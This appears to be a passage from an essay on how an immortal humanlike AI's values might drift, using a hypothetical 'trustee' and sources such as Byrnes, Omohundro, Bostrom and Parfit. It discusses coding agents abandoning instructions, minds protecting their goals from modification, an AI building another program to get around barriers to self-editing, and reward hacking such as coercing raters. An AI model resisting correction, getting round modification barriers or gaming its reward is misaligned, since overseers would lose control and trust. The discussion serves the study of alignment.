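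The corridor is an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, rightly notes that writers on this subject usually pick cases where it is moderately obvious what a human would want. Wei Dai looked for harder ones in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). He suggests that people ordinarily see the world as made up of themselves, other people and dumb matter, and that human values apply to those things. Physics does not divide the world this way. People mostly avoid the resulting crisis by keeping their everyday model and using physics only when they need it, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. He doubts that this will keep working once people can have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

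The trustee might run into that problem. Suppose it has believed since 1700 that every petitioner deserves an equal hearing, and a digital petitioner arrives as 1,000 copies. If the trustee counts them as one, 999 minds can complain that it has ignored them. If it counts them as 1,000, whoever makes the most copies gets the most attention. In 1700 each petitioner had one body, one mind and one life, so the trustee never had to decide which of these it was counting. The two answers are equally reasonable continuations of the old value. The definitions of drift and revision don't help much here, because the trustee of 1700 may have no opinion on how to count copies.

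LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives losing one's religion as its human example. Wei Dai thinks this is too mild an example, if it is one at all, because a world of people and matter without gods is still much like the world the believer knew. One of his commenters replies that it makes a huge difference to somebody who derived every duty from the will of God. If the trustee of 1700 lost its faith, it would still have a reason to feed the poor if it felt sorry for them, but not if it had fed them only because God commanded it.

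Byrnes describes a related difficulty for minds that learn from reward. A built-in system keeps labelling experiences as good or bad, and these labels train the mind's gut reactions. If the training continues, new technology will eventually produce situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. If it stops, the mind's understanding of the world will go on changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did. So freezing the trustee's gut reactions in 1700 would not have been enough to freeze its values.

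But some concepts are less fragile than others. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's, and the guarantee holds approximately if the conditions are approximately met. It also cites evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts, such as the fact that language works. If "pain" meets the conditions and "honour" doesn't, the trustee's aversion to causing pain should survive changes in its worldview better than its concern for its honour. However, nobody has shown which moral concepts meet the conditions.

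Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, attributes a broader claim to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that knowing evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want outside the conditions that formed it. This would make the trustee's future even harder to predict, because the England or Boston of 1700 that formed it is long gone. But the claim seems too strong for humanlike minds, since emigrants also leave the conditions that formed them and often keep their religion, their manners and their loyalty to their families.

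### The same arguments in a different order

Two copies of one mind can end up with different values if they hear the same arguments in a different order, because each copy judges later arguments with ideas it took from earlier ones. Suppose the trustee can't decide whether to supervise its tenants or let them run their own lives. One copy first reads about a meddling inspector who ruined a family. When it later reads about a tenant who drank away the rent, it wonders what drove him to drink. Another copy reads about the tenant first, and when it gets to the inspector, it assumes he had his reasons.

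A small model shows how large this effect can get. Let x be a copy's confidence that tenants should be left alone, starting at 50%. Suppose an argument persuades a copy in proportion to how far it already agrees with the conclusion. An argument for freedom then closes a fraction x of the gap between x and 100%, and an argument for supervision closes a fraction 1 − x of the gap between x and zero. A copy that hears the argument for freedom first rises to 75% and then falls to about 56%, while a copy that hears the argument for supervision first falls to 25% and then rises to about 44%. If each copy keeps hearing both arguments in the same order as before, their confidence levels diverge quickly.

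| Pairs of arguments heard | Copy that hears freedom first | Copy that hears supervision first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

After reading the same ten arguments, five on each side, the copies are almost certain of opposite conclusions.

The result comes from the assumption that a copy's present opinion affects how much an argument moves it. If every argument carried a fixed amount of evidence and the copies kept a running total, they would agree after each complete pair, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. A careful mind could try to reason like this, but it is hard to do with moral arguments because a good one often changes what the mind notices in all the others.

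Order also matters only when the mind starts out fairly undecided. In the model, a copy that starts above about 62% ends up favouring freedom, and one that starts below about 38% ends up favouring supervision, whichever argument comes first in each pair. The trustee's firmest convictions would then become more extreme in a predictable direction, and chance would settle only the questions on which it was undecided.

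There is some evidence of directional change in language models. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on coding tasks where an instruction conflicted with another value, such as convenience against security. The agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, values they seemed to hold strongly, but resisted pressure to give up those values. Violations also tended to increase during a session, which the researchers attribute to repeated exposure to arguments that fitted the agents' values. One model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted little except in one experiment, where it was told to favour privacy and then pushed towards usefulness. However, these agents were departing from instructions, and their underlying values may not have changed. The study suggests that existing leanings affect which pressures work, but it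 can't show what a mind would value after a century.

### Whether the mind would notice

Someone might object that the trustee would notice this happening. Byrnes's optimist says human culture has drifted with barely any forethought, in "more of a random walk", because nobody is in charge of it. The optimist expects a single powerful AI to plan ahead. The trustee also has complete records, so it could count how many widows it housed in each decade, notice that the number was falling, and ask why.

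Byrnes's pessimist replies that a mind that wants a certain outcome and also wants to respect society's norms may gradually and unintentionally shift the norms until they permit the outcome. The optimist answers that the part of the mind that cares about norms would notice the pattern and object. Byrnes ends up thinking this failure is possible in practice but avoidable in principle, and he is willing to trust an AGI to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

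That seems right for large, fast changes in a value the mind already thinks about. It is less convincing in the case of the widows. The trustee would have to judge whether it had become colder or the widows had become less needy, and it would rely on its present sense of who is respectable, which is what changed. Consulting a saved copy would help if the trustee thought to do so and was bothered by what it found. But a trustee that has gradually come to care less about widows may look at the falling numbers and conclude that it used to be sentimental.

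Predicting each mind's drift would not be enough if the trustee were one of many. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, few of the simulated personas changed their values, yet the spread of values across their society still differed systematically from the one the researchers had intended. The researchers don't claim that their simulation matches how human values change over time. But it shows that someone who checked each member for drift could find very little and still miss a distortion in the whole population.

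Watching for drift could also make a mind less willing to learn. William Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, argues that an AI capable of pioneering science would have to be open to value drift, because radical inquiry can overturn the concepts in which its goals are stated. He probably overstates this, since many scientists have changed their view of matter and still believed that murder was wrong. But a trustee that refused to think about what a person is, for fear that its values might change, would be badly prepared for the petitioner with 1,000 copies.

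### Changes that only look like drift

Some of the change called drift may not involve values at all. In a talk listed under Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Hanson says that when people talk about values they often mean shifting signs of loyalty to a faction, or symbols that people coordinate around, and not the fixed anchors that decision theory assumes. If the trustee backed one political party in 1750 and its rival in 1850, it might have been pursuing the same ends both times. Other changes, such as its rejection of slavery, may be revision. Counting all of these as drift would greatly exaggerate how much the trustee's values had wandered.

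This is a good reason to distrust long lists of changed opinions, but it doesn't apply to the case of the widow, where the trustee had no argument to offer its earlier self. It also doesn't help when two copies give excellent reasons for opposite views. Each might persuade the original trustee if it spoke first, so the original's approval would not show that either copy had changed its view in response to good reasons.

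The remaining hope is that reflection would eventually make the values of such copies converge again. Forethought thinks institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough might end up behaving very similarly, whatever values they started with, for example if careful thinkers can discover moral truths. It also doubts that intelligent beings will always be unpredictable a thousand years ahead. If that is right, the differences between the copies are temporary, and an undying mind has more time than any human philosopher to overcome them.

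Human philosophers' failure to converge on one ethical theory is weak evidence about minds with thousands of years to think, because each philosopher has had only a few decades. The model of the two copies is more worrying, because in it extra time makes the disagreement worse. Reflection would bring the copies to agree only if it led each one to reconsider the arguments it had dismissed early on. Even then, the trustee of 1700 could not count on keeping its values, since minds that start with very different values can't all reach the same view unless most of them change a great deal.

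## The view that inborn drives would keep its values within bounds

In the random-walk model, the trustee's preference for mercy could end up about 18 points from where it started, because nothing pulled it back. A humanlike mind's inborn drives might pull it back. If helping people keeps feeling good, a trustee that has grown cold towards widows should find coldness less satisfying than its old kindness, and become kinder to them again. Steve Byrnes's account of the brain supports a version of this view, though his posts also give reasons to doubt that it would hold for thousands of years.

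### How drives retrain values

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two kinds of lifelong learning. One changes beliefs, as when somebody hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda but still wants the same things as before. The other changes what a person wants. Somebody who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again, while somebody who becomes depressed may lose interest in things that have stopped being pleasant. The reward that changes wants comes from innate drives, which stay the same while learned values keep moving towards whatever the drives reward.

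In an earlier post, *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward), Byrnes contrasts this with the idea that children pick up values and are then stuck with them. He thinks children learn to think and act in ways that feel rewarding around their parents, then around their friends, and later in ways that suit adult life. He allows exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias. But over the years people move house, change jobs and fall in love, which makes them try many ways of living. They tend to keep the ones that suit their drives.

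One commenter on the post objects that there are so many possible ways of living that it may take more than a lifetime to get from one to another. For a mind that never dies, this is almost an argument in Byrnes's favour, since it would have time to find a way of life that a human with the same drives would miss. But it would have to keep looking, and the trustee has had the same job since 1700 and has never made a large change such as emigrating or divorcing.

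### Sympathy, approval and pride

Byrnes thinks that people are decent mostly because of two social drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same mechanism applied to a friend's feelings about you. If the trustee houses a family, it enjoys their relief through Sympathy Reward and, if they think well of it for helping, enjoys that through Approval Reward.

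*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes how Approval Reward can grow into pride. People enjoy imagining how an absent friend would react to them, and some even care how they would look to a cartoon character. Eventually they think of themselves as honest people or generous hosts, and they enjoy living up to that picture in private.

A person can come to take pride in something because of the people they admire, as with Bob and his wine-loving friends. Pride can also start with something the person already enjoys. If Bob loves the taste of wine, he will find other people's enthusiasm for it exciting, start to admire them, and then be proud to be someone they would admire. Byrnes thinks his own scrupulous honesty arose this way, from a dislike of feeling confused and a delight in understanding things.

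This difference matters a great deal for a mind that outlives everyone it admires. If the trustee's honesty grew out of an inborn dislike of confusion, that source remains after the trustee's neighbours have died. Byrnes admits that he is hazy about some details of how this second route works, so the mechanism is hoped for but not established.

### What happens when the reward stops

A simple rule for learning from reward is

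V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the strength of a learned value, r is the reward on the latest occasion, and α is the learning rate. It works like the trustee's estimate of loan repayments, with rewards in place of readings. Byrnes thinks the brain uses something like temporal-difference learning, which also takes expected later rewards into account, but the simpler rule is enough to show how a drive can anchor a value.

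Let α be 0.05. Suppose the trustee values keeping inconvenient promises at 1, because people's gratitude has always given it a reward of 1 for doing so. If the gratitude stops and nothing replaces it, each further promise it keeps lowers the value by 5% of what remains, so after n occasions V is 0.95ⁿ. Suppose instead that a run of ungrateful tenants has pushed the value down to 0.2 and gratitude then returns.

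| Further occasions | Value after its reward stops | Value pushed down to 0.2, with its reward continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

After 50 occasions, the unrewarded value is almost gone, while the rewarded one has recovered from about 92% of the damage. Because the rate is the same in both cases, a mind that recovers quickly from bad influences will also quickly lose good values that stop bringing any reward.

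Adding this pull to the random walk changes the result completely. If each year's learning still moves the trustee's preference for mercy by a random amount with standard deviation s, and one rewarded occasion a year closes 5% of the gap, the standard deviation of its position settles at

s / √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 3.2s

With s at one point, that is about 3.2 points, and it stays there however long the trustee lives.

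But the pull has to keep up with the mind's experience. A trustee that thought 100 times faster but still dealt with people once a calendar year would undergo 100 random shifts between corrections, and the figure would settle at about 32 points. That is still a limit, but on a 100-point scale it allows most of the range between cruelty and kindness.

The pull is towards whatever brings reward now. If the trustee's neighbours stop thanking it for keeping promises and start thanking it for clever ways out of them, it will learn by the same rule to value evasion. An unchanging drive holds the trustee to its outlook of 1700 only if its surroundings keep triggering the drive as they did then.

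### A mind with no peers

The simple rule changes a value only when an occasion arises. If the trustee were alone for a century, with no petitioners and no promises to keep, the value it places on promises would neither weaken nor recover.

Byrnes imagines being offered a button that would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens, in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know, he could never meet the aliens, and they might not have faces. To explain this, he suggests a rough account of human sympathy in which the brainstem contains crude detectors for human faces, voices and touch. When these detect someone, the brain updates a learned model of what it is like for another person to be involved. When nobody is there, the updating pauses, but the model still reacts to thoughts about other people. On this account, people can care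 about those who are absent, and they don't unlearn compassion by spending time alone.

If that is right, a solitary mind might keep its sympathy for a long time. But it would also keep learning other things, which could change its idea of who deserves sympathy, as the financial crash changed the merchants'. If that change were a mistake, the mind would not meet anyone like the widow who could correct it.

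A mind could also have company but no equals. Byrnes's pessimist says that approval makes people cooperate when they have similar power, because they can catch and shame each other. Byrnes himself, when tempted to lie, imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A mind much cleverer than everyone around it could think of lies that nobody would discover, so the thought of getting caught would stop occurring to it.

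The optimist replies that this misdescribes Byrnes's motive. Byrnes seems to be protecting his pride in being honest, since he worries about being caught even in lies that wouldn't much bother the listener, and he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. The pessimist thinks such pride needs occasional real approval and real exposure. The optimist hopes that if humans do need this, designers could find the mechanism responsible and adjust it.

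Under the update rule, the pessimist seems to have a point about the trustee. If it tells its tenants a comforting lie and they thank it, it gets a reward for lying. The tenants don't penalize the lie, though the trustee's own pride may. One other trustee able to read its accounts might therefore do more to keep it honest than a thousand grateful tenants. But peers would help only if they disapproved of the right things, since a group of minds that had all come to admire evasion would reward each other for it.

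### What twins show about the pull of genes

Human lives offer a partial test. Byrnes thinks heritable differences in the strength of people's innate drives are a major reason why adult personalities are heritable. If drives pull learned values back after other influences have displaced them, genes should explain more of the differences between people once they leave home and their parents' influence weakens.

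Researchers can estimate this from twins. Identical twins share almost all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Let I be the correlation between identical twins on some attitude, and F the correlation between fraternal twins. On the simplest assumptions,

share of the differences due to genes = 2(I − F)

share due to a shared upbringing = 2F − I

share due to everything else, including errors of measurement = 1 − I

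As an invented example, suppose that at age 15 the correlation is 0.6 for both identical and fraternal twins. Genes then explain none of the differences in the attitude, and shared upbringing explains 60%. If at 30 the correlation is still 0.6 for identical twins but has fallen to 0.35 for fraternal twins, genes explain 50% and shared upbringing explains 10%.

In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009) followed twins through childhood and adolescence and combined the results with a single round of data on adult twins of different ages. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before young adulthood. The influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early 20s, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among those who had left their parents' home, and it remained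 stable throughout adult life.

One would expect this if parents push their children's attitudes away from what suits them and that pressure later stops. But it doesn't show that innate drives cause the change, because genes can also affect a person's attitudes through how other people treat them. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes repeats the sociologist Christopher Jencks's example of an imaginary society that starves and bullies red-haired children. Their test scores would suffer, so genes for red hair would look like genes for low intelligence.

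Byrnes says that for most adult traits in rich countries, such studies attribute about half the differences between people to genes and almost none to a shared upbringing. Politics and religion only partly fit this pattern. Upbringing strongly affects which religion people belong to. He cites work by Hatemi and McDermott which found that it also strongly affects which party people identify with, but not how liberal or conservative they are overall. Somebody may keep their childhood party but settle into whichever wing of it suits them.

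Other evidence gives upbringing a larger role. Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021) quotes a study of 394 adoptive and biological families with children over 30. Adopted children get their genes and their upbringing from different parents, which helps separate the two influences. For most of the seven political attitudes studied, parents influenced their adult children both through genes and in other ways. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the parental environment mattered most for political orientation and egalitarianism. If some of what parents teach lasts past 30, inborn dispositions affect those attitudes either weakly or slowly.

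*Twin Studies of Political Behavior* criticizes how the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing used the twin method to conclude that genes significantly influence ideology. It objects to the method's assumptions and says that molecular techniques have largely replaced it. One common worry is that people may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, which would make genes look more important than they are. Researchers have checked this by studying twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical or fraternal. Byrnes quotes the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, who thinks these tests make the assumption of equal treatment "at least reasonable" but advises against taking precise estimates seriously.

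A larger difficulty is that heritability describes differences between people in one population. Almost everybody has two arms, and most exceptions are due to accidents, so the number of arms has low heritability even though genes cause people to grow them. Similarly, a drive that everyone shared equally could hold all human values within bounds without showing up in a twin study. High heritability would not show that values stay the same either, because two identical twins could both become far more tolerant between 1970 and 2020 and remain as similar as ever. Byrnes himself says in a comment that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who lived among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people, would probably have had quite different goals.

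### How wide the bounds are

Some people have kept slaves and others have campaigned against slavery, though their inborn drives were much the same. The trustee's drives did not stop it from lending to slave traders. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that for most of history people felt little compassion for suffering right in front of them, and that much of morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning. His example is utilitarianism, which he says few people before the 18th century would have found natural.

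Byrnes replies that people absorb culture, especially from those they regard as high-status, because their drives make them want to. Inborn drives also push in several directions at once, and a moral movement can draw on compassion, justice, curiosity, spite or the enjoyment of power. He grants that drives may not fully determine which values people end up with, but points out that no movement campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. Drives therefore rule out some values, though the example suggests that the limits are very wide, and a mind could stay within them and still keep slaves.

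Part of the reason is that sympathy depends on how the mind sees others. Byrnes thinks the inborn detectors reliably respond to family members, for example, and reliably ignore bacteria. Culture and self-interest have a lot of influence over the cases in between. Attending to another person's pain is unpleasant, so people have a motive to shut it out, and often do so without noticing. If the trustee looked closely at a slave ship, it would feel terrible and lose a profitable client. It could avoid both by thinking of the people on board as cargo, without any change in its drive for sympathy.

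Human nature also includes drives that reward hostility. Byrnes describes a Schadenfreude Reward, which makes people enjoy the suffering of those they regard as enemies, and a Provocation Reward, which makes them enjoy picking fights. He thinks developers can and should leave both out of an AGI, or perhaps set them very low. A mind that copied a human more faithfully would have them, and it might be kind or cruel to a new group of petitioners depending on whether it first met them as friends or as enemies.

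Byrnes uses the growth in American support for gay marriage as evidence that adults don't get stuck with what they learned as children, though he exaggerates when he says that almost nobody opposes it now. The same change is evidence against the view that inborn drives keep values within narrow bounds, because people's drives could hardly have changed in so short a time. In the trustee's case, a change of similar size in the other direction would be more worrying, and its drives might allow that just as readily.

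### A mind that can edit its drives

Suppose that by 1850 the trustee has become proud of its thrift, and notices that it keeps wanting to forgive unpaid rent out of pity. It then has a reason to reduce its capacity for pity, if it can. Its later decisions will be thriftier, and nothing will be left to make it regret the change.

The mind would use its learned values to decide which drives to keep, even though the drives were supposed to correct those values. A trustee that was still kind might strengthen its sympathy, but if its values had already drifted, it might remove that sympathy, which was the only thing that would have brought them back. Over a very long life its values would lapse many times, and a single edit during one of those lapses would be enough to remove the drive.

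In a note to his 2026 post, Byrnes acknowledges that an AGI might undo its designers' choices by modifying itself or building successors. He thinks that if his plans work at all, they will be reflectively stable, meaning the AGI would not want to undo them, but he adds that he hasn't thought about it too carefully. The claim seems most plausible for pride. A mind that is proud of its compassion would be ashamed to delete it, whereas one that merely finds compassion unpleasant would have little reason to keep it. People sometimes take drugs to feel less, so a humanlike mind might be tempted to remove compassion it found unpleasant.

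### The visceral reaction updating dilemma

Even if the trustee left its drives alone, it isn't clear that those drives should keep retraining its gut reactions forever. In 2026 Byrnes called this problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma".

A mind that keeps updating may learn to exploit flaws in its reward. Innate drives only roughly capture what a designer wants, and the longer they train a mind, the more closely its desires fit them, flaws included. An AI rewarded through human feedback might learn to kidnap people's families to force them to give it good marks. Byrnes expects sympathy to have a similar flaw. On its own, a strong desire for people to feel good could lead a powerful AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He relies on Approval Reward to counter this, because it leads people to respect each other's wishes, but nobody knows how strong each drive should be.

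In 1750 the trustee's best way of seeing relieved faces was to give families houses. Suppose a drug later makes homeless people perfectly content at a hundredth of the cost. Each dose gives the trustee the same reward as a house did, so the trustee may gradually come to value handing out the drug. It would still be responding to its original drive for sympathy, but that drive would be making its values worse.

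Stopping the updates in 1750 would avoid this, but the old lessons would remain attached to old concepts. The trustee, having learned to pity people in rags, might feel nothing for a well-dressed tenant about to be ruined by debt. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats this as the major danger of stopping. A person who meets a strange new case can think about it from several angles and check how each one feels, which means consulting their social instincts again. A mind that has stopped learning from its drives might form a preference almost at random, dislike everything unfamiliar, or become indifferent because its new concepts have no feeling attached to them. In an ontological crisis, many of its concepts could fail in this way at once. Byrnes also mentions the lesser danger that the values it keeps will depend on what it happened to have learned before the updates stopped.

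Designers could pause some updates and allow others. Human sympathy may already work like this, if it learns only when other people are present. Byrnes has since withdrawn part of the lesson he drew from that example, which associated pausing updates with normal, kind social feelings. He now thinks that pausing by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. In a phobia, the thought of a spider produces fear, and the fear confirms itself, so meeting thousands of harmless spiders may not correct it. He now thinks people are kind because the reward depends on whether they believe others are happy. One commenter warns against assuming that a moderate amount of updating is safe, because a mind can have the problems of too much and too little updating at once.

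Byrnes tentatively suggests that reward should mostly keep updating the mind's reactions, while the AGI uses its own foresight to protect the values it cares about. He also proposes starting with an AGI that thinks about the future and advises people, so that it would do much of its thinking before radical new technologies existed. That would delay some, but not all, of the situations in which its reactions are likely to fail.

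He supports continued updating partly because humans already live this way, but humans have only done it for one lifetime at a time. Someone who spends sixty years learning to win approval through flattery eventually dies, and their grandchildren start with similar drives but without that practice. The trustee would keep everything it had learned about flattery and go on getting better at it.

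## The view that it would fix its values on purpose

If the trustee could foresee that three centuries of rewards would turn it into an expert flatterer, it might decide to stop its values from changing. Some writers on AI think almost any capable mind would do this. Their argument doesn't depend on human nature, and people don't always behave as it implies.

### The argument for goal preservation

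Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made a similar argument under the name "goal-content integrity". The argument starts from the premise that a mind chooses its actions by its present values. Its actions in 2100 will depend on the values it has then, and if those are different, its actions will probably serve its present values less well. So if it can influence its later values, its present values give it a reason to prevent the change.

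Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into burning them. The agent would then be working against what it used to want, so it has good reason to guard against this change while it still loves books.

Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, the things a mind wants for their own sake. The trustee could switch from almshouses to rent subsidies if it learned that subsidies housed more people, because its aim would be the same. He also thinks the motive to preserve final goals is in a sense more basic than survival for software that can easily make exact copies of itself. A trustee that cared only about housing the poor would rather hand the charity to a stranger with the same aim than live on as a miser.

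A change in values can do more harm over a longer life. Suppose the trustee houses 100 families a year and would house only 20 if it became a miser. A human trustee ten years from retirement could then fail to house 800 families, but one with a thousand years left could fail to house 80,000.

The argument shows that a mind has a reason to keep its goals, but other reasons may outweigh it, and Bostrom lists several. An agent might adopt a new goal because others can see its goals and will trust it more, or simply because they care what its goals are. It might want to become a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one, or drop goals that are unlikely to matter enough to justify the storage they take up. Omohundro adds that an agent could give itself a desire for revenge even when revenge harms it, and let potential attackers know. Apart from saving storage space, these are ordinary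 human motives, so they should matter a good deal to a humanlike mind, although Omohundro regards such exceptions as odd cases.

### Whether a humanlike mind would reason this way

Omohundro describes an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. He expects capable minds to turn themselves into such agents because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without becoming better off by their own standards. A mind that examined itself would want to remove faults like this, write down its goals and protect them.

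The trustee's values are less tidy. It cares about mercy and good order, and which one it favors depends partly on whom it is dealing with. To write down a utility function, it would have to decide how many evictions a quiet street is worth, which it has never had an opinion on. Putting its values into a form it could preserve would therefore change them. It might also see little need to do so. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker who will exploit them, and the same seems true of many inconsistent values.

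Bostrom also observes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. Sometimes they even choose a change in advance. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

Many people welcome moral growth and would be disappointed to learn that at eighty they would still hold every moral opinion they held at twenty. The wish to grow is one of their present values, so it changes what the argument for goal preservation recommends without refuting it. A trustee that wants to become wiser has reason to protect that wish and leave many of its other values open to change.

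Even a trustee with no such wish could lose by fixing its values. Doing so would prevent revision as well as drift, and missing a revision is a loss by the earlier self's own standards. Let d be the chance that the trustee's values will drift over the next century if it does nothing, and L the loss this would cause, as judged by its present values. Let r be the chance of a revision, and G the gain that the present trustee would see in it if it knew the reasons. If fixing its values costs nothing else, it is worthwhile only when

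dL > rG

Suppose the trustee has a 10% chance of becoming a miser and housing 80 fewer families a year, so dL is 8. Suppose it also has a 20% chance of finding good reasons to help people it now turns away, and that its present self, if it knew those reasons, would value the change as much as housing 50 more families a year. Then rG is 10, and the trustee should leave its values open. If the chance of finding such reasons were only 10%, rG would be 5 and the trustee should fix its values.

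Nobody knows these numbers for a real mind, but they help explain why the argument looks so strong for an AI that only wants to make paperclips. New facts might change how it makes them, but no argument could show it, by its own standards, that it should want something else. G is therefore zero, and any risk of drift is a reason to lock its goal. For a humanlike mind that suspects it may be wrong about slavery or something equally serious, G is above zero, so a risk of drift is not enough by itself to justify locking its values.

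### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who takes precautions against his future self. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes the case. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent even if he asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist and regard the man who asks her to break the promise as only "his corrupted later self".

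His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. Normally the person who received a promise can release the other from it, but the wife may feel that she made this one to a young man who is no longer there to release her. Parfit (1973) had already argued in *Later selves and moral principles* that personal identity consists in psychological and physical connections that come in degrees. He thought a past commitment binds the later self less when those connections are weak.

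This view supports the older man as well as his wife. If he is hardly the same person as the young socialist, he can complain that a near stranger gave away his estate. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complicated than Parfit thought, and that his view of persons might be far harder to live by than he allowed.

If the nobleman were digital, his wife could ask a saved copy of his younger self whether she should still keep her promise. The copy might release her from it if she told him something he hadn't known when he asked her to make it.

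The Russian's precaution is much milder than fixing his values. It controls what happens to the land, but he can still decide at 45 that socialism is foolish. It also leaves the final decision to his wife, who could break her promise and consent to revoking the gift if it turned out to be a disaster for the peasants.

The promise is weak because it covers every change of mind. He might want the land back because he has grown used to comfort, which would be drift. Or he might still care about the peasants but have learned that the land comes with debts that would ruin them. The promise requires his wife to refuse in both cases. The young man could have added an exception for good reasons, but then she would have had to judge which reasons were good. He could hardly have listed them in advance, since the arguments most likely to change his mind were ones he had never heard.

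### Misjudging how much one will change

The Russian seems unusual in expecting his ideals to fade. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how they would have answered ten years earlier, and others predicted how they would answer ten years later. The study compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds expected by the age of 40 with the change that 40-year-olds remembered since 30. Young, middle-aged and older people all remembered more change than they expected. In a smaller study about music, people would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, but only $80 for a concert now by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

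This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers compared their personality results with a separate survey that tested the same people about ten years apart, but the results on values rely on memory. The 30-year-olds and 40-year-olds also belonged to different cohorts, and one cohort may have lived through a more eventful decade.

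The questionnaire results also have a statistical problem. Suppose somebody knows that their concern for tradition will move by 10 points over the next decade, but not whether it will rise or fall. Their best single prediction is their present score, so they would report an expected change of zero. Ten years later they would remember a change of 10, and would seem to have had the illusion even though they knew all along how much they would change. The concert prices are harder to explain this way, because somebody who expected their tastes to change should offer less for a ticket to a concert ten years away.

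If the illusion is real and a humanlike mind shares it, the mind might think drift unlikely and take no precautions. Or it might make the opposite mistake, deciding that it has little left to learn about right and wrong and would lose nothing by fixing its values. The trustee of 1700 could have looked back at the burning of heretics, felt that the hard part of moral progress was over, and locked in its acceptance of slavery along with its other values.

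The illusion makes both d and r look too small in the formula, so it doesn't show which mistake is more likely. How hard it is to protect a value may matter more. People rarely take elaborate legal steps to guard against their future opinions, because such steps are troublesome and don't work very well. A digital mind that could fix a value quickly and easily might do it hastily, for example after one bad week.

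### Editing oneself

People can already change their own preferences by finding new friends, reading different newspapers, meditating or taking drugs, but they don't always get the results they wanted. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill expects digital people to have far more control, because their beliefs and preferences would be in code or in the connection strengths of a neural network. Digital people who understood that network well enough could make precise changes to their preferences.

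He imagines a religious zealot who chooses to be certain that their religion is true, so that no evidence could change their mind, and a political extremist who makes their support for a party irrevocable to show their loyalty. He also thinks ordinary people might face strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable horror of views their community finds repugnant.

These people don't need to reason like Omohundro's agents. The extremist wants other people's good opinion, and Byrnes's Approval Reward would give a humanlike AGI the same motive. In 1750, a group of planters might offer to double their donations if the trustee made its respect for their property permanent. The trustee could accept because the money would house more families and it enjoyed being trusted, without thinking about the long-term stability of its values. I think a humanlike mind is more likely to lock in a bad value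 this way than by calculating what will happen over the next thousand years.

A mind that fixed its values could also make itself want to keep them. MacAskill's example is somebody who chooses to want to obey a favourite religious teacher and to want to keep having that preference. Omohundro explains why the second preference matters. He doubts that barriers can stop an intelligent system from modifying itself if modification would serve its goals. Even if its designers made it feel sick at the thought of altering its own code, it could build another program to make the change. But a mind that wants to keep its preference has no motive to get around the barriers.

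A mistake in fixing its values would be dangerous, because an edit that goes slightly wrong might also remove the wish to correct it. For this reason, Omohundro expects minds to study themselves carefully before making changes. A humanlike mind would need particular care, since its values are mixed up with its knowledge of the world. Locking in the trustee's respect for property, for example, would not stop it from changing its mind about what counts as property.

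### Restoring a copy and taking a vote

The trustee could avoid editing itself and rely on saved copies. Keeping them intact is the easy part. If each stored copy of a bit has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, taking the majority value reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Forethought describes a similar way to protect a running computation, which is to divide it into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer would destroy every copy inside it, so the trustee would also need copies in other places.

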